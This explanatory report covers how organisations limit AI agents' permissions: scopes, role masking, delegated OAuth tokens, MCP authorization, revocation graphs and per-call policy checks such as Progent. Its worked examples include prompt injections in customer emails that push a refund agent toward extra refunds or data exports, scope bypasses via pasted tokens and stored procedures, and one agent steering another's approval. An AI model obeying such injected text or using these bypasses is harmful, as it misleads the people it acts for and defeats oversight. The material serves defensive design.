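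It is also unclear how quickly changes take effect. According to Snowflake's documentation, they apply from the next request, even in open sessions, but Kawabata writes that open conversations don't pick them up. An administrator who tightens a scope in an emergency should check the sessions already running.

### Agent permissions in Business Central

Business Central, Microsoft's business-management software, treats each agent as a user with its own permissions. When a person schedules a task, the agent can use only the permissions that both of them hold, according to Microsoft, which describes the feature as a preview. An agent that lacks permission to post sales orders can't post them for a person who has it, and an agent that may read the list of items for sale can't read it for a person who may not. The rule sets no separate upper limit, but the agent's own permissions serve as one if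 only an administrator can change them.

The user whose permissions apply can change partway through a task. When an agent stops to ask for help, it continues with the permissions of whoever responds, who may not be the person who scheduled the task. Suppose a trainee starts a task and the agent gets stuck on a missing order number. If her manager supplies the number, the rest of the task runs with the manager's permissions, though the manager may think she has only answered a question. Anything a hostile email put into the agent's context earlier is still there when the agent starts using the manager's permissions.

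Microsoft also lets administrators use an agent's *profile* to limit the screens and buttons available to it. Microsoft recommends building a profile that contains only what the agent needs. For example, an administrator can remove every action from the customer page or switch off deletion there.

### Role masking in ServiceNow

ServiceNow, whose software runs companies' IT helpdesks and other internal services, lets an administrator choose whose roles an agent uses. According to ServiceNow's *Implement access control in Now Assist AI agents*, an agent can run as a *dynamic user*, which takes on the roles of whoever started it, or as an *AI user*, which has fixed roles of its own. An agent that runs as an AI user can complete a task even when the person who started the agent lacks the necessary roles.

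*Role masking* limits dynamic users. The administrator lists approved roles, and the agent gets only those that the user who started it also has. The administrator can apply a mask to a whole workflow, to an agent within it and to each tool the agent uses. Agents inherit all of the user's roles unless the system setting for role masking is "true", according to ServiceNow's *Enable Role Masking for Agents*.

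Role masking doesn't apply to AI users, which affects the permissions of everything they start. ServiceNow's *Role masking in AI agents* explains that when a workflow runs as an AI user and calls a masked agent, the agent gets only the roles that are both on its approved list and held by the AI user. These don't depend on the roles of the person who started the workflow. Suppose a trainee may look up orders but not refund them, while the AI user's roles and the agent's approved list both allow refunds. If the trainee is allowed to start the workflow, the agent can issue refunds for her, even though every step follows the rule.

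An organisation sometimes wants an agent to do things that the user cannot. An employee who has no access to the payroll database should still be able to have her new address entered there, and a strict intersection of her permissions and the agent's would prevent this. If the organisation lets the workflow exceed her permissions, it has to rely on restricting who may start the workflow and tightly limiting what it can do.

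### When a ceiling doesn't apply

Snowflake applies an administrator's limits on agents only when it recognises that an agent is active. It recognises its own agents automatically, and outside agents if they connect in certain ways. But Snowflake's *Agent identity* warns that an outside agent using only a user's *programmatic access token*, a key that lets software log in as that user, does not count as an agent, so the limits don't apply if a user pastes such a token into an agent's settings. An agent that types commands into the user's own browser window would presumably also look like the user to Snowflake.

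In Snowflake, an application can attach a scope to a token that it obtains for one task. The scope applies to every session opened with that token, whether or not Snowflake detects an agent. But the application's developers choose the scope, so it protects a company only if they choose well. Snowflake suggests that administrators also set a limit that the application can't loosen.

Even in a recognised session, an agent can do more than the scope seems to allow. Blocking a role stops the agent from switching to it, but other roles that inherit its privileges still have them. If an analyst's everyday role inherits the privileges of a blocked administrator role, her agent can still use them.

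Stored procedures, small programs kept in the database, can also get round a scope. Some run with their owner's privileges instead of the caller's. An agent that may only read data but may also run procedures can change data by calling one of these, much as Tymshare's users could overwrite the billing file by running the compiler. The scope that Kawabata tested allowed the agent to run procedures throughout the account, as does Snowflake's own example of a read-only production database. Kawabata's test procedure ran with the caller's privileges, so his results don't show how large this gap is. An administrator who wants production to be truly read-only has to check which procedures can write to it, or prevent agents from running them.

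### Permissions that don't fit the task

A ceiling can work as intended and still allow the wrong refund. In the kettle example, the five extra 60-dollar refunds are each below the limit of 100, and the worker has permission to issue them. The intersection of the ceiling and her permissions therefore allows them, whether or not she asked for them.

Noyan (2026) points out in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* that when ceilings are based on job roles, an engineering agent has the same ceiling when it summarises a document as when it investigates a failure in a live system. In Noyan's example, summarising a page needs one permission, but the ceiling allows 12 others. Noyan proposes a further layer that predicts which permissions each task needs, which raises the separate problem of narrowing permissions to a task.

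Some permissions are also harmless individually but dangerous together. The programmer Simon Willison uses the term *lethal trifecta* for an agent that can read private data, receives text from strangers and can send information out. A prompt injection can make such an agent send the private data to an attacker. Noyan addresses this by banning particular combinations. In the company he invented for his study, an agent that can query the database can't also send external email or make web requests. If the other rules would have allowed both, the system removes the external email and web access.

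An agent handling refunds reads order records and customers' emails, so it already has the first two parts of the trifecta. In the worked example, it lacks the third only because the worker can't send email. If she could, the intersection would allow the agent to email the customer, who might be the attacker. Banning the combination would prevent that, but it would also stop the agent from sending any customer a legitimate reply about an order.

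### Gatekeeping and composition

Dangerous combinations can also spread across several agents. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, describes two ways this can happen.

- *Gatekeeping* is the power to approve or enable someone else's access without having that access oneself. If the shop used one agent to approve refunds above 100 dollars and another to pay them, the approving agent would have no access to money, and a review of its permissions might miss how much it controls.
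- *Composition* means that what an agent can bring about depends partly on the other agents it can influence. One agent can influence another by writing something that the other reads, or by sending it messages.

In Parisel's worked example, one agent requests a release and another decides whether to grant it. The requesting agent can't approve its own request, but it writes to the evidence queue that the deciding agent reads, so it could steer the decision with misleading evidence. Parisel uses the term *decision manipulation* for cases like this, where an agent can influence the agent that controls its access. Applying the intersection rule to each agent separately wouldn't reveal the problem, because each has only the permissions its job requires.

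To find such pairs, Parisel draws a map of which agents can influence which. He includes a link only if the two agents' permissions are far enough apart in the organisation, as measured by a *blast radius*:

blast radius = F × 2^−(2D + 1)

D is the depth of the smallest organisational unit that contains both resources, with the whole company at depth zero. F ranges from 1 to 2 and rises with the sensitivity of the data. The requesting agent can write a market-risk report in Finance, and the deciding agent can read a deployment policy in Engineering. Both departments belong to Operations, at depth 1, so D is 1. F is 1.75, so the blast radius is 1.75 × 1/8, or about 0.22. Parisel sets the threshold at exactly this value, so the link appears on the map and the method reports the pair.

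The result depends heavily on that threshold. If the deciding agent lost its permission to read the deployment policy, which is unrelated to the evidence queue, the widest remaining gap would lie within Finance, at depth 2. The blast radius would fall to 1.75 × 1/32, or about 0.05. The method would no longer report the pair, although the requesting agent could still write the evidence for its own request. Parisel leaves such local interactions to ordinary controls, but an agent that handles refunds and one that approves them would probably belong to the same department.

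Parisel presents the method as a way to find arrangements that deserve review, and a positive result doesn't show that one agent has ever misled another. The model also leaves out timing and conditional approvals, and he illustrates it only with an invented company. His definitions are useful even without the formula, because an administrator can use them to list which agents approve requests and who writes the material those agents read, which a small shop could do on paper.

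### Who sets the ceiling, and what a tight one costs

Administrators usually set the upper limit on an agent's permissions, but they often don't know what each team needs its agents to do. ServiceNow handles this by letting business units independently add roles to a shared agent's approved list, according to its *Role masking for AI agents*. A central administrator then doesn't have to understand every team's work, but the list may grow with each team that uses the agent. A role added for one team's task is also available whenever someone who holds that role uses the agent for anything else.

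Noyan's study gives a rough idea of how often a ceiling can block ordinary work. He used a language model to generate 600 office tasks for his invented company, then compared the permissions they needed with each department's ceiling. In 46 instances, a task needed a permission that the ceiling didn't allow, which is at most about 8% of the tasks. Revising the policy and the tasks together reduced the number to three. The tasks are synthetic, so the rate in a real company could be quite different. The count also leaves out permissions that a ceiling should have blocked but didn't, so a ceiling that allowed everything would score zero.

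Kawabata's scope had a similar fault. He allowed the agent to write data in the sandbox, but Snowflake treats creating a table as a separate kind of operation, so the agent couldn't create one until he added another permission. One of Snowflake's ready-made scopes also refused calls to user-defined functions, even though part of the documentation lists them as allowed. These mistakes are easy to fix if someone notices the refusals and knows which setting caused them. Snowflake's error message helps with this because it includes the name of the scope responsible.

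Administrators can find many of these problems before they block anyone's work. Business Central can record the permissions that a workflow uses, and the administrator can then give those to the agent. Some of Snowflake's early customers started with read-only agents, watched what the agents did and then wrote a more specific scope. Noyan suggests an observe-only period, in which the system logs actions that the stricter rules would refuse but still allows them. The agent keeps its wider access meanwhile, so this is a poor way to introduce limits on irreversible actions.

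If a ceiling is too tight, people will find ways around it. When a customer is owed 140 dollars and the agent's limit is 100, the worker can issue the refund by hand, which takes a few minutes and puts a person in charge of the larger payments. But if the ceiling blocked half of her routine refunds, she would be tempted to connect the agent another way. If she did so by pasting in a token that the service couldn't tell apart from her own login, the agent would have more access than under a looser ceiling.

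## How a service knows which agent is acting, and for whom

The commerce service can cap an agent's refunds at 100 dollars only if it can distinguish the agent's requests from the worker's. When the agent uses her logged-in browser or her access token, all the requests arrive with the same credential. The service must then either let the agent do everything she can do or restrict her as well. Snowflake's limits on agents fail this way when a user pastes her own access token into an agent's settings. Some companies also prefer not to identify their agents to the service, as Perplexity did with its shopping agent on Amazon.

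### Impersonation, separate accounts and delegation

An agent can present itself to a service in three ways. Under *impersonation*, it uses the worker's credential, and the service can't tell them apart. With a *separate account*, it signs in as itself. Under *delegation*, it presents a credential that names the agent as the one acting and the worker as the person it acts for.

| | Impersonation | Separate account | Delegation |
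|---|---|---|---|
| Who the service sees | The worker | The agent | The agent, acting for the worker |
| Can it apply limits to the agent alone? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Can it apply the worker's own limits? | Yes | Only if it learns about her some other way | Yes |
| How the shop stops the agent | End the worker's session or replace her credential | Disable the agent's account, for everyone who uses it | Stop issuing tokens for this agent and this worker |

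To apply the intersection rule, a service must know both the agent and the user, so delegation suits it best. A separate account makes more sense when no user is involved, as with an agent that compares the day's refunds with the bank statement every night.

In security advice from July 2026, Microsoft writes that teams consistently fail to decide whether an agent acts under its own identity, a user's delegated access or a mix of the two. The problem tends to surface during an incident, when the logs may show which tool the agent called, but investigators can't work out who authorised the call or whether it was within the agent's intended scope.

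Zhou and Zhang point out that tasks sharing one model can have different identities and grants. So the name "helpdesk-agent" in a log identifies a particular deployment, or in practice whatever software holds that deployment's key. It doesn't show which model chose the refund or what text influenced the choice.

### A delegated refund, step by step

OAuth has a standard procedure for obtaining a delegated token, *token exchange* (RFC 8693). An *authorization server* issues the tokens. In the simplest version of the refund, the shop runs this server and the commerce service has agreed to trust it.

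1. The worker signs in, and the agent host receives a token that represents her. This is the *subject token*.
2. The agent has its own credential, which the shop created when it set the agent up. This is the *actor token*.
3. The host sends both to the authorization server and asks for a token that can read orders and issue refunds at the commerce service.
4. The authorization server checks whether this agent may act for this worker. If so, it issues a new token with only the access the task needs.
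5. The host attaches the new token to the refund request.

The new token might contain these fields:

```json
{
  "iss": "shop-login",
  "sub": "worker-27",
  "act": { "sub": "helpdesk-agent" },
  "aud": "commerce-service",
  "scope": "orders:read refunds:create",
  "exp": 1791371400
}
```

The authorization server signs the token, so any change to a field makes the signature invalid. The commerce service checks that the signature is valid, that it trusts the issuer (`iss`), that the token is meant for this service (`aud`, the *audience*), that the scope covers refunds, and that the token hasn't expired. The expiry time is given in seconds since the start of 1970, and here it represents 11:10 UTC on October 7, 2026. The service uses the subject (`sub`) and actor (`act`) fields to apply both the worker's permissions and the agent's 100-dollar cap to the request, and to log the refund under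 both names.

The exchange helps if the customer's email tricks the agent into trying to export the customer list. The commerce service refuses because this token doesn't allow the export, even though the worker's own login does. The token's scope still allows a refund on any order. Another OAuth extension, RFC 9396, lets a token specify details such as the order and the amount, but they only help if the commerce service enforces them.

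A product can support RFC 8693 without identifying the agent. The actor token is optional, and an exchange without one can produce a token that names only the worker, which is impersonation again. The standard also lets the authorization server decide how narrow the new token is. A buyer learns more from looking at a token the product has issued than from its list of supported standards.

An ordinary access token also works for anyone who copies it. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) recommends short-lived tokens because requests made with a stolen token look legitimate to the service. Some research designs keep the credential away from the agent. In SUDP, which Zhou and Zhang describe, the user approves a standardised description of an operation, and a separate custodian holds the credentials and carries out only the operation that matches the description.

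### The MCP authorization rules

The authorization rules of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) date from July 28, 2026. They remain optional and cover servers reached over the web. They should stay in force for the rest of 2026, because MCP's roadmap now schedules the next release of the specification for March 30, 2027, instead of December 2026.

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets rules that build on OAuth 2.1, a draft update of OAuth 2.0. Under these rules, a server refuses any client that has no token and sends it the location of details about the server's authorization server. The user then approves access in a browser, and the client receives a token that it sends with every later request.

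Each token should work at only one server. When the client asks for a token, it must name the server it wants to use, and every server must reject tokens issued for any other. Suppose the worker also connects her agent to a parcel-tracking server that turns out to be malicious. That server receives a token whenever the agent looks up a parcel, and it might be able to use the token at the shop's refund server if the refund server didn't check which server the token was issued for. This protection depends on the authorization server putting the intended recipient into the token, which not all authorization servers do.

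MCP also forbids a server from passing on the token it received. Many MCP servers are intermediaries, so the refund tool might belong to a connector company whose server calls the commerce service. The connector then has to obtain a separate token from the commerce service's authorization server. This ensures that each token is used only with the service it was issued for, but the rule doesn't require the second token to name the worker or the agent. If the connector uses one account for all its customers, the commerce service can identify only the connector.

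An intermediary can also become a confused deputy. Some connectors identify themselves to the commerce service by one fixed client name, whichever program is calling them. Once the worker has approved that name, the commerce service may not ask her again when an attacker's program connects through the same connector. The Model Context Protocol therefore requires such a connector to get the user's consent for each newly registered client before forwarding that client's request.

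The rules on scope are looser. A client should request the scopes listed in the server's refusal. If the refusal lists none, the client should request every scope on the server's published list. Under the Model Context Protocol, that list is meant to contain only the minimum scopes for basic use, but the server's developers decide what goes on it. If they include a scope for exporting customer data, an agent that only looks up orders may request that scope too.

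The Model Context Protocol (MCP) does not yet have a standard way to recognise the agent itself. Its August 2026 roadmap says that authorization assumes a person approving access in a browser, while more and more callers are agents running in the cloud for a user who isn't present. According to MCP's more detailed plan, existing servers often make do with pasted keys and long-lived tokens. The plan includes work on agent identity and on giving sub-agents narrower authority than their parents. It also includes *proof of possession*, in which the client signs its requests with a private key, so that a copied token is useless without the key.

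The commentary blog API Evangelist (2026) approves of the plan because it reuses existing standards, including RFC 8693. Until that work is finished, a service that needs a token like the one in the refund example has to arrange it outside the core MCP rules.

### Letting the employer's identity provider decide

Under the standard MCP procedure, each employee approves each server separately. An optional extension gives this decision to the employer's *identity provider*, the system through which staff sign in to their work programs. Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* describes the sequence:

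1. The worker signs in through the identity provider, and the client receives a token showing who she is.
2. The client asks the identity provider to exchange this for a signed statement, called an ID-JAG, that it can present to the MCP server's authorization server.
3. The identity provider checks company policy, including her groups and roles, before issuing the statement.
4. The client exchanges the statement for an access token at the MCP server's authorization server, and the worker never sees a consent screen.

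MCP Directory's *MCP Enterprise-Managed Authorization, Explained (2026)* identifies the exchange in step 2 as an RFC 8693 token exchange. There are two exchanges because two organisations are involved. The shop's identity provider confirms the worker's identity, and the commerce service's authorization server issues the token that the commerce service accepts.

The extension became stable on June 18, 2026, and is off by default. Okta is the first supported identity provider, according to the Model Context Protocol's announcement. Claude, Claude Code, Cowork and the code editor Visual Studio Code support the extension as clients. Asana, Atlassian and Figma are among the companies whose servers support it.

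The extension turns a user-level permission into a platform-level limit. The worker can't connect a server the shop has refused, and she can't connect her personal account to a work tool by mistake. But every server the administrator has approved for her connects automatically when she first logs in, so an agent she wants only for refunds may also start with access to the project tracker and the design files.

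According to the extension's documentation, revoking an employee's access also takes effect immediately in all clients. This is true for new tokens, because the identity provider can refuse to issue another statement. But a client that already has an access token can keep calling the server without going back to the identity provider, so a token issued just before the revocation would presumably work until it expired, unless the server's authorization server cancelled it. An administrator who relies on quick revocation needs to know how long the access tokens last.

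### Passing authority to further agents

Suppose the helpdesk agent's drafting helper needs to read order 4417 but should not be able to issue refunds. The host can request another token exchange. The new token would name the helper as the current actor and, within the same field, list the helpdesk agent as an earlier actor. Under RFC 8693, the service bases its decision on the current actor and treats earlier actors as information only.

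Each exchange needs a trip to the authorization server. *Macaroons*, a type of credential that Birgisson and colleagues introduced in 2014, avoid this by letting the holder narrow a credential without asking anyone. They use an HMAC, a function that combines a secret key with a message to produce a short code. Nobody can compute the code without the key or work backwards from the code to the key. The commerce service creates the first code with a secret key *k*, and each added condition produces a new one:

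s₀ = HMAC(k, identifier)

sᵢ = HMAC(sᵢ₋₁, conditionᵢ)

The holder has the identifier, the list of conditions and the latest code. It can add a condition by using the latest code as the key for the next, but it can't remove one without the previous code, which it can't recover. The commerce service knows *k*, so it can recompute the whole chain, compare the result with the holder's code and check every condition. If the host adds "order 4417 only" and the agent then adds "read only", the helper can't issue a refund even if text in the customer's email is used to take full control of it.

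This works only if the agent gives the helper the narrowed copy and keeps the wider one to itself. Someone also has to choose the conditions. Zhou and Zhang describe CAPMAS, a system that matches permissions to the meaning of the task and then issues macaroons. The cryptography prevents later agents from widening the access, but it can't correct conditions that were poorly chosen at the start. The commerce service must also be able to evaluate each condition, so "only if the customer is really owed the money" wouldn't work.

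Two other proposals deal with who may delegate to whom. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South and colleagues, 2025) extends existing login protocols so that a credential links a user, her agent and the permissions she has given it. SAGA covers agents that contact each other. According to Zhou and Zhang, it separates permission to contact an agent from authorization of the requests that follow, and limits how many requests a token allows. A customer's shopping agent could then ask the shop's agent about the kettle without being able to order a refund.

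### Withdrawing one delegation

Revocation gets complicated when several agents share a helper. Suppose the shop's helpdesk agent and its returns agent both delegate refunds to a payments agent, which delegates to a bookkeeping agent at an outside accounting firm. If the shop withdraws the helpdesk agent's delegation, the payments agent should keep working, since the returns agent still authorises it.

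Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, turn this into an exact rule. They draw the delegations as a graph, G, with an arrow from each agent to every agent it delegates to. An agent has authority if some unbroken path of arrows reaches it from a trusted starting point, such as the shop. Withdrawing one arrow, e, should cut off exactly these agents:

T(e, G) = reach(G) \ reach(G \ {e})

Here reach(G) is the set of agents that have authority before the withdrawal. The formula removes those that still have it afterwards, leaving the agents whose every path used the withdrawn arrow. In the example, this remaining set is empty.

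Simpler methods can cut off too many agents or too few. A *tree cascade* cuts off the agent at the end of the withdrawn arrow and everything below it, so it would stop the payments and bookkeeping agents even though the returns agent still needs them. A cascade that follows only the shop's own records can miss agents elsewhere. If only the helpdesk agent had delegated to the payments agent, the payments and bookkeeping agents should both lose their authority, but this cascade would not reach the bookkeeping agent at the accounting firm.

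When several delegations are withdrawn at once, checking each withdrawal separately can leave an agent wrongly authorised. If the shop withdraws both delegations to the payments agent, that agent should stop. But checking each withdrawal against the original graph cuts off nobody, because the other delegation is still there, and combining the two results doesn't change that. In 39,991 simulated batches on random graphs, this shortcut left at least one agent wrongly authorised about 21% of the time. The system has to remove all the withdrawn delegations from the graph before it works out who has lost authority. This matters most in an emergency, when administrators are likely to revoke many delegations together.

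Liu and colleagues ran 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times each in LangGraph, a framework for building agents. In 13 of the combinations, at least one agent had more than one delegator. Across 1,960 single withdrawals, the tree cascade cut off exactly the right agents 35.7% of the time, and the cascade limited to one company's records did so 49% of the time. VERA did so every time, but this is nearly true by definition because VERA's own rule determines which agents should be cut off.

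The simpler methods' error rate is the more useful result, but it depends on how common shared agents are, and the researchers chose the controlled workflows they tested. Shared agents also appeared in eight of 18 graphs extracted from other developers' LangGraph applications.

The computing cost is small. A service doesn't have to trust the shop's calculation, because VERA supplies signed proof of who keeps authority and who loses it. Liu and colleagues give these medians over 30 generated graphs:

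| Agents in the graph | Work out who loses authority | Check the signed proof | Check the whole signed graph instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.17 ms | 46 ms | 61 ms |
| 2,000 | 2.15 ms | 464 ms | 644 ms |

The service pays this cost when it receives a revocation, so ordinary tool calls don't slow down.

VERA doesn't solve the problem of getting revocations to services, and a service that hasn't yet received one will keep accepting requests. The rule that one surviving delegation path is enough is a policy choice. If refunds needed approval from both the helpdesk and the returns agent, losing either approval should stop the payments agent. If an attacker has stolen the payments agent's key, the shop should cut that agent off entirely, however many others still delegate to it.

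### Advice for organisations

According to an article in The Hacker News that promotes the security company Token Security, joint government guidance on the careful adoption of agentic AI services covers five kinds of risk: privilege, authentication, accountability, design and behaviour. Managing at least the first three depends on knowing which agent is acting and for whom.

Microsoft recommends giving every agent its own identity, with a named owner and a written purpose, instead of a shared secret or a reused service account. If two agents share a secret, no one can tell from the logs which one acted, and replacing the secret interrupts both. An agent should keep the same identity from task to task. Any extra privileges should be temporary, and the agent should return to a minimal role when the work is done.

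Microsoft also wants every service further down the chain to check the agent's role and scope on each call, even if an earlier component has already done so. For the refund, the log would record:

- the agent, its role and the scope in effect
- the worker it acted for
- the order and the action taken
- the time, and an identifier that connects the agent's request to the commerce service's own record

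Microsoft advises organisations to practise shutting an agent down, including cancelling its tokens and reversing its actions, before they need to. Microsoft sells identity software, so it has a commercial interest in this advice, but independent researchers want much the same. Surapani and colleagues argue that every consequential action should be traceable to a person, stay within what that person delegated, and be open to challenge afterwards. They found few documented deployments that reliably achieve all three.

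### What a valid token leaves open

A valid token shows who is asking and on whose behalf, but it doesn't show that the request serves the user's purpose. In the refund example, requests for the five extra refunds in the customer's email would pass every check on the token, and both names would be correct. The log would help the shop find out what happened and stop the right agent, but only after the refunds had been paid.

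Restrictions can also disappear before they reach the service. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user lets an agent send one approved summary to Alice, and the system records both limits correctly. But the credential it issues contains only a general permission to send mail, so the mail service can check the credential correctly and still deliver something else to Bob. Either the mail service has to check the content and recipient itself, or another component has to enforce those limits before the request reaches it.

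A token also doesn't record what has happened since it was issued. Zhou and Zhang describe an agent with permission to buy one item that delegates the purchase to two others, each with a limit of one. Each stays within its limit, but together they buy two items. The same could happen with the kettle if two helpers each had permission to make one refund of 60 dollars. Preventing this requires a shared record in which one helper reserves the refund before making it, so that the other can't reserve it too.

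Revoking an agent's token can stop the agent from reading more orders, but it doesn't recall data the agent has already sent out. If the connection fails just after the agent requests a refund, revocation blocks a second attempt, but the shop still has to check with the commerce service whether the customer has been paid.

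## Checking each action against a policy

An agent can still refund the wrong order even if its token correctly identifies both the agent and the worker. To prevent this, the shop can have a policy enforcement point check the refund, including the order number and amount, against a written policy before the commerce service receives it.

Ready-made agent frameworks don't necessarily include such a check. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) audited LangChain, LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, and found that by default they all limit which tools an agent has but don't authorise each call based on its arguments. An agent with the refund tool can therefore refund any order, for any amount its credential permits.

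### A refund of 180 dollars

Suppose a customer reports a broken coffee machine that cost 180 dollars, and the worker types, "Refund order 4431." The shop lets agents refund up to 100 dollars without a manager. When the agent requests the refund, the enforcement point receives this:

| Information | In this request |
|---|---|
| User | The worker |
| Agent | The helpdesk agent |
| Tool | `issue_refund` |
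| Arguments | Order 4431, 180 dollars |
| Task | Refund order 4431 |
| History | The agent has read order 4431 and refunded nothing |

The shop's rule for this tool has three lines, one for each possible outcome:

```
issue_refund:
    deny    if order is not task.order
    ask     if amount > 100     (a manager decides)
    allow   otherwise
```

The enforcement point works down the rule:

1. The order in the request matches the order in the task, so the first line doesn't apply.
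2. The amount is 180, which is more than 100, so the outcome is "ask". The enforcement point holds the call and shows it to a manager.
3. If the manager approves, the host sends exactly this call, once. If she refuses, the host returns an error with the reason, and the agent can tell the worker.

The 60-dollar refund for the kettle would go straight through. The policy's first line would block the five extra refunds requested in the kettle customer's email, because none of them is for the order in the worker's task. The token checks and the 100-dollar ceiling would have allowed those refunds.

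This works only if the value of `task.order` comes from the worker's message or the helpdesk ticket. Surapani and colleagues warn against basing decisions on facts supplied by the model the policy is supposed to control. If the agent filled in `task.order`, an email containing injected instructions could change both the request and the value the rule compares it with.

The manager also needs enough information to decide. Surapani and colleagues argue that a bare "Allow this action?" prompt is useless. They want the prompt to show the operation, its arguments, the kind of data involved and the sources that influenced the request. They also want the reviewer to be able to accept, refuse, edit or narrow the action. The manager's approval can't override a limit set elsewhere, such as the commerce service's own cap on agents.

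### Why the check sits outside the model

A language model may decide differently when somebody rewords a request without changing its meaning, but a policy check that compares 180 with 100 gives the same answer whatever the customer's email contains. Tran, Dhesi and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem*, add that an agent can't reliably block its own leaks, because it would be enforcing a rule meant to restrain it.

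A simple rule takes almost no time to evaluate. Most of the delay comes from sending the request through another component, or from asking a model or a person. Surapani and colleagues rate the delay as low for a check beside the model and moderate for one at a gateway, but these are ratings, not measurements. For checks that use a model, *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) cites published benchmarks in which Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, takes 0.6 to 1.0 seconds to start answering. A much smaller model running locally takes from tens to several hundred milliseconds. At one second per check, a task with ten tool calls would take ten seconds longer.

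Maintaining the rules is probably the bigger burden. A rule depends on the names and meanings of a tool's arguments, which the tool's maker can change. If the commerce service switched from cents to dollars, a limit of 10,000 cents would become a limit of 10,000 dollars. A tool can also start sending data to another company without any change to its name or arguments. Surapani and colleagues therefore want each policy tied to a particular version of a tool and checked again when the tool changes.

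### Rules on calls and arguments

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a research system that enforces rules much like the refund rule. A policy in Progent is a list of rules, each of which covers one tool and sets conditions on its arguments. Progent blocks any call that matches no rule. A language model writes the first policy from the user's task and proposes changes as the agent gathers more information.

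In their example, a user asks an agent to do whatever an email from Alice with the subject "TODOs for the week" asks for.

1. The first policy allows only a search for that email.
2. The email asks for a summary of the user's recent emails, posted to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service. The model proposes rules for reading emails, looking up the account and posting. These widen the policy, so they need approval.
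3. The agent finds that the user's Slack name is "alice", and the model proposes allowing posts only to that name. This narrows the policy, so Progent applies it automatically.
4. One of the recent emails contains an injected instruction to forward the inbox to an attacker. Even if this tricks the model into proposing a rule that allows sending email, that would widen the policy and need approval. Without it, Progent blocks the email.

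An *SMT solver*, a program that checks whether logical conditions can all be true together, determines whether a change widens the policy. Shi and colleagues call the resulting guarantee *monotonic confinement*, meaning that a change made without approval can remove permitted calls but not add any. Replacing one permission with another must therefore count as widening. Changing "post to alice" to "post to bob" still leaves one permitted recipient, but it allows a call that the old policy blocked.

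Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides prompt injections in the material agents read while doing office tasks. On another benchmark, ASB, it cut the rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. Shi and colleagues report that agents stayed as useful on both. Only 6% of policy updates on AgentDojo needed approval.

These results are strong and the approval burden looks light, but the few remaining decisions are difficult. In the example, the legitimate request in step 2 and the attack in step 4 both come from emails, and the approver has to tell them apart. A developer can also configure Progent to approve every widening automatically, which would remove the guarantee.

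### From operations to required permissions

A rule about `issue_refund` doesn't cover a different tool that cancels an order and returns the money. Progent would block the second tool until somebody wrote a rule for it. *AC4A* avoids duplicate rules by describing permissions in terms of resources. Each permission combines a resource with an action, such as reading a particular month of a calendar. An application's developer arranges its resources in a tree, such as a calendar's years, months and days, and supplies code that works out which permissions a call needs. AC4A then checks whether the agent's permissions cover those the call needs.

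The shop might group orders under customers and grant the permission "refund, order 4417". Both tools that issue refunds would need that permission, and the one that also cancels orders would need "cancel, order 4417" as well. An administrator could then write the policy without knowing every tool by name.

The check is only as accurate as the developer's description. AC4A has no information about what a resource represents and doesn't check whether its value makes sense. If the developer forgot that cancelling an order also refunds it, an agent with only the "cancel" permission could issue refunds, and AC4A would not flag the problem. An attack test would also miss this error unless it used the cancelling tool.

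### A gateway beside each agent

An organization with many agents has to keep their policies consistent. Tran and colleagues propose managing the policies centrally and enforcing them in a gateway, or *sidecar*, beside each agent. The central system distributes the rules but doesn't make individual decisions. The sidecar intercepts every tool call, message to another agent and outside request.

A router in the sidecar sends clear cases, such as a refund above the limit, to a rule engine. It sends cases that depend on context to a separate model, which considers the task, the user's intent, the sensitivity of the data and the agent's recent actions. The sidecar can allow or deny the request, remove sensitive parts, or ask a person. For example, it could let the agent send a customer's address to a parcel company but remove her purchase history.

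Because the sidecars are separate from the agents, a shop could use the same rules for agents from different makers. The weak point is the model that judges context. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could manipulate the context the agent supplies to get a forbidden action approved. The sidecar also can't control what an outside company does with data after receiving it. Tran and colleagues offer the design as a reference architecture and report no tests of it, so there is no attack rate or task-completion rate to compare with Progent's.

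### Who writes the policy

Administrators can review and test their own rules before any agent uses them, and an attacker's email can't change those rules. But administrators can't anticipate every task. A rule that suits refunds for broken goods may be too strict for a product recall and too loose for a customer who has claimed five refunds this month.

*Conseca* instead generates a policy for each task. According to *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025), a language model receives the user's request and the context the developer has marked as trusted. It then produces limits on the tools, with a plain-language reason for each. The developer can have the user approve the limits before work starts, and fixed code enforces them.

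More trusted context makes a policy more precise but gives attackers more ways to influence it. If Conseca could rely on the shop's order records, it could limit a refund to the 60 dollars the customer paid. But if those records include a gift message that the customer typed, she could influence the policy through it. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) also argues that the agent's planner reads untrusted text even though the policy generator doesn't, so an attacker who controls the planner could have it guess the policy and propose steps that look harmless individually but do damage together.

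*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) organises tool calls into a hierarchy of permissions and looks for the smallest set that covers the agent's plan. The user then approves that set. The smallest set isn't always unique. In Google's catalogue of 517 programming interfaces, a method may list several scopes, any one of which is enough to use it. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that MiniScope settles such choices by assigning weights to permissions, without discussing whether there is only one best answer. Suppose one set exposes all of the worker's emails and another exposes all of her files. Neither set contains the other, so the choice depends on which she minds exposing more.

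An unnecessarily intrusive plan is a bigger problem. Zhou and Zhang compare a plan that processes approved records locally with one that collects more data and sends it to an outside analysis service. A perfect calculation of the second plan's permissions would still expose more than the task requires. They would have the agent look for a plan that fits within the permissions it already has:

π ∈ Π such that A(π) ⊆ G

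Here Π is the set of plans that would do the job well enough, A(π) is the set of permissions that plan π needs, and G is the set of permissions the user has granted. The agent should ask for more permissions only if it finds no plan in Π that needs only those in G.

A system can also fix an agent's permissions when it receives the task, before the agent reads anything an attacker might have written. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) presents CapScope, which does this for coding agents. CapScope predicts a ceiling on permissions for the whole task before the agent sees any repository text or tool output, and helpers can receive only permissions under that ceiling.

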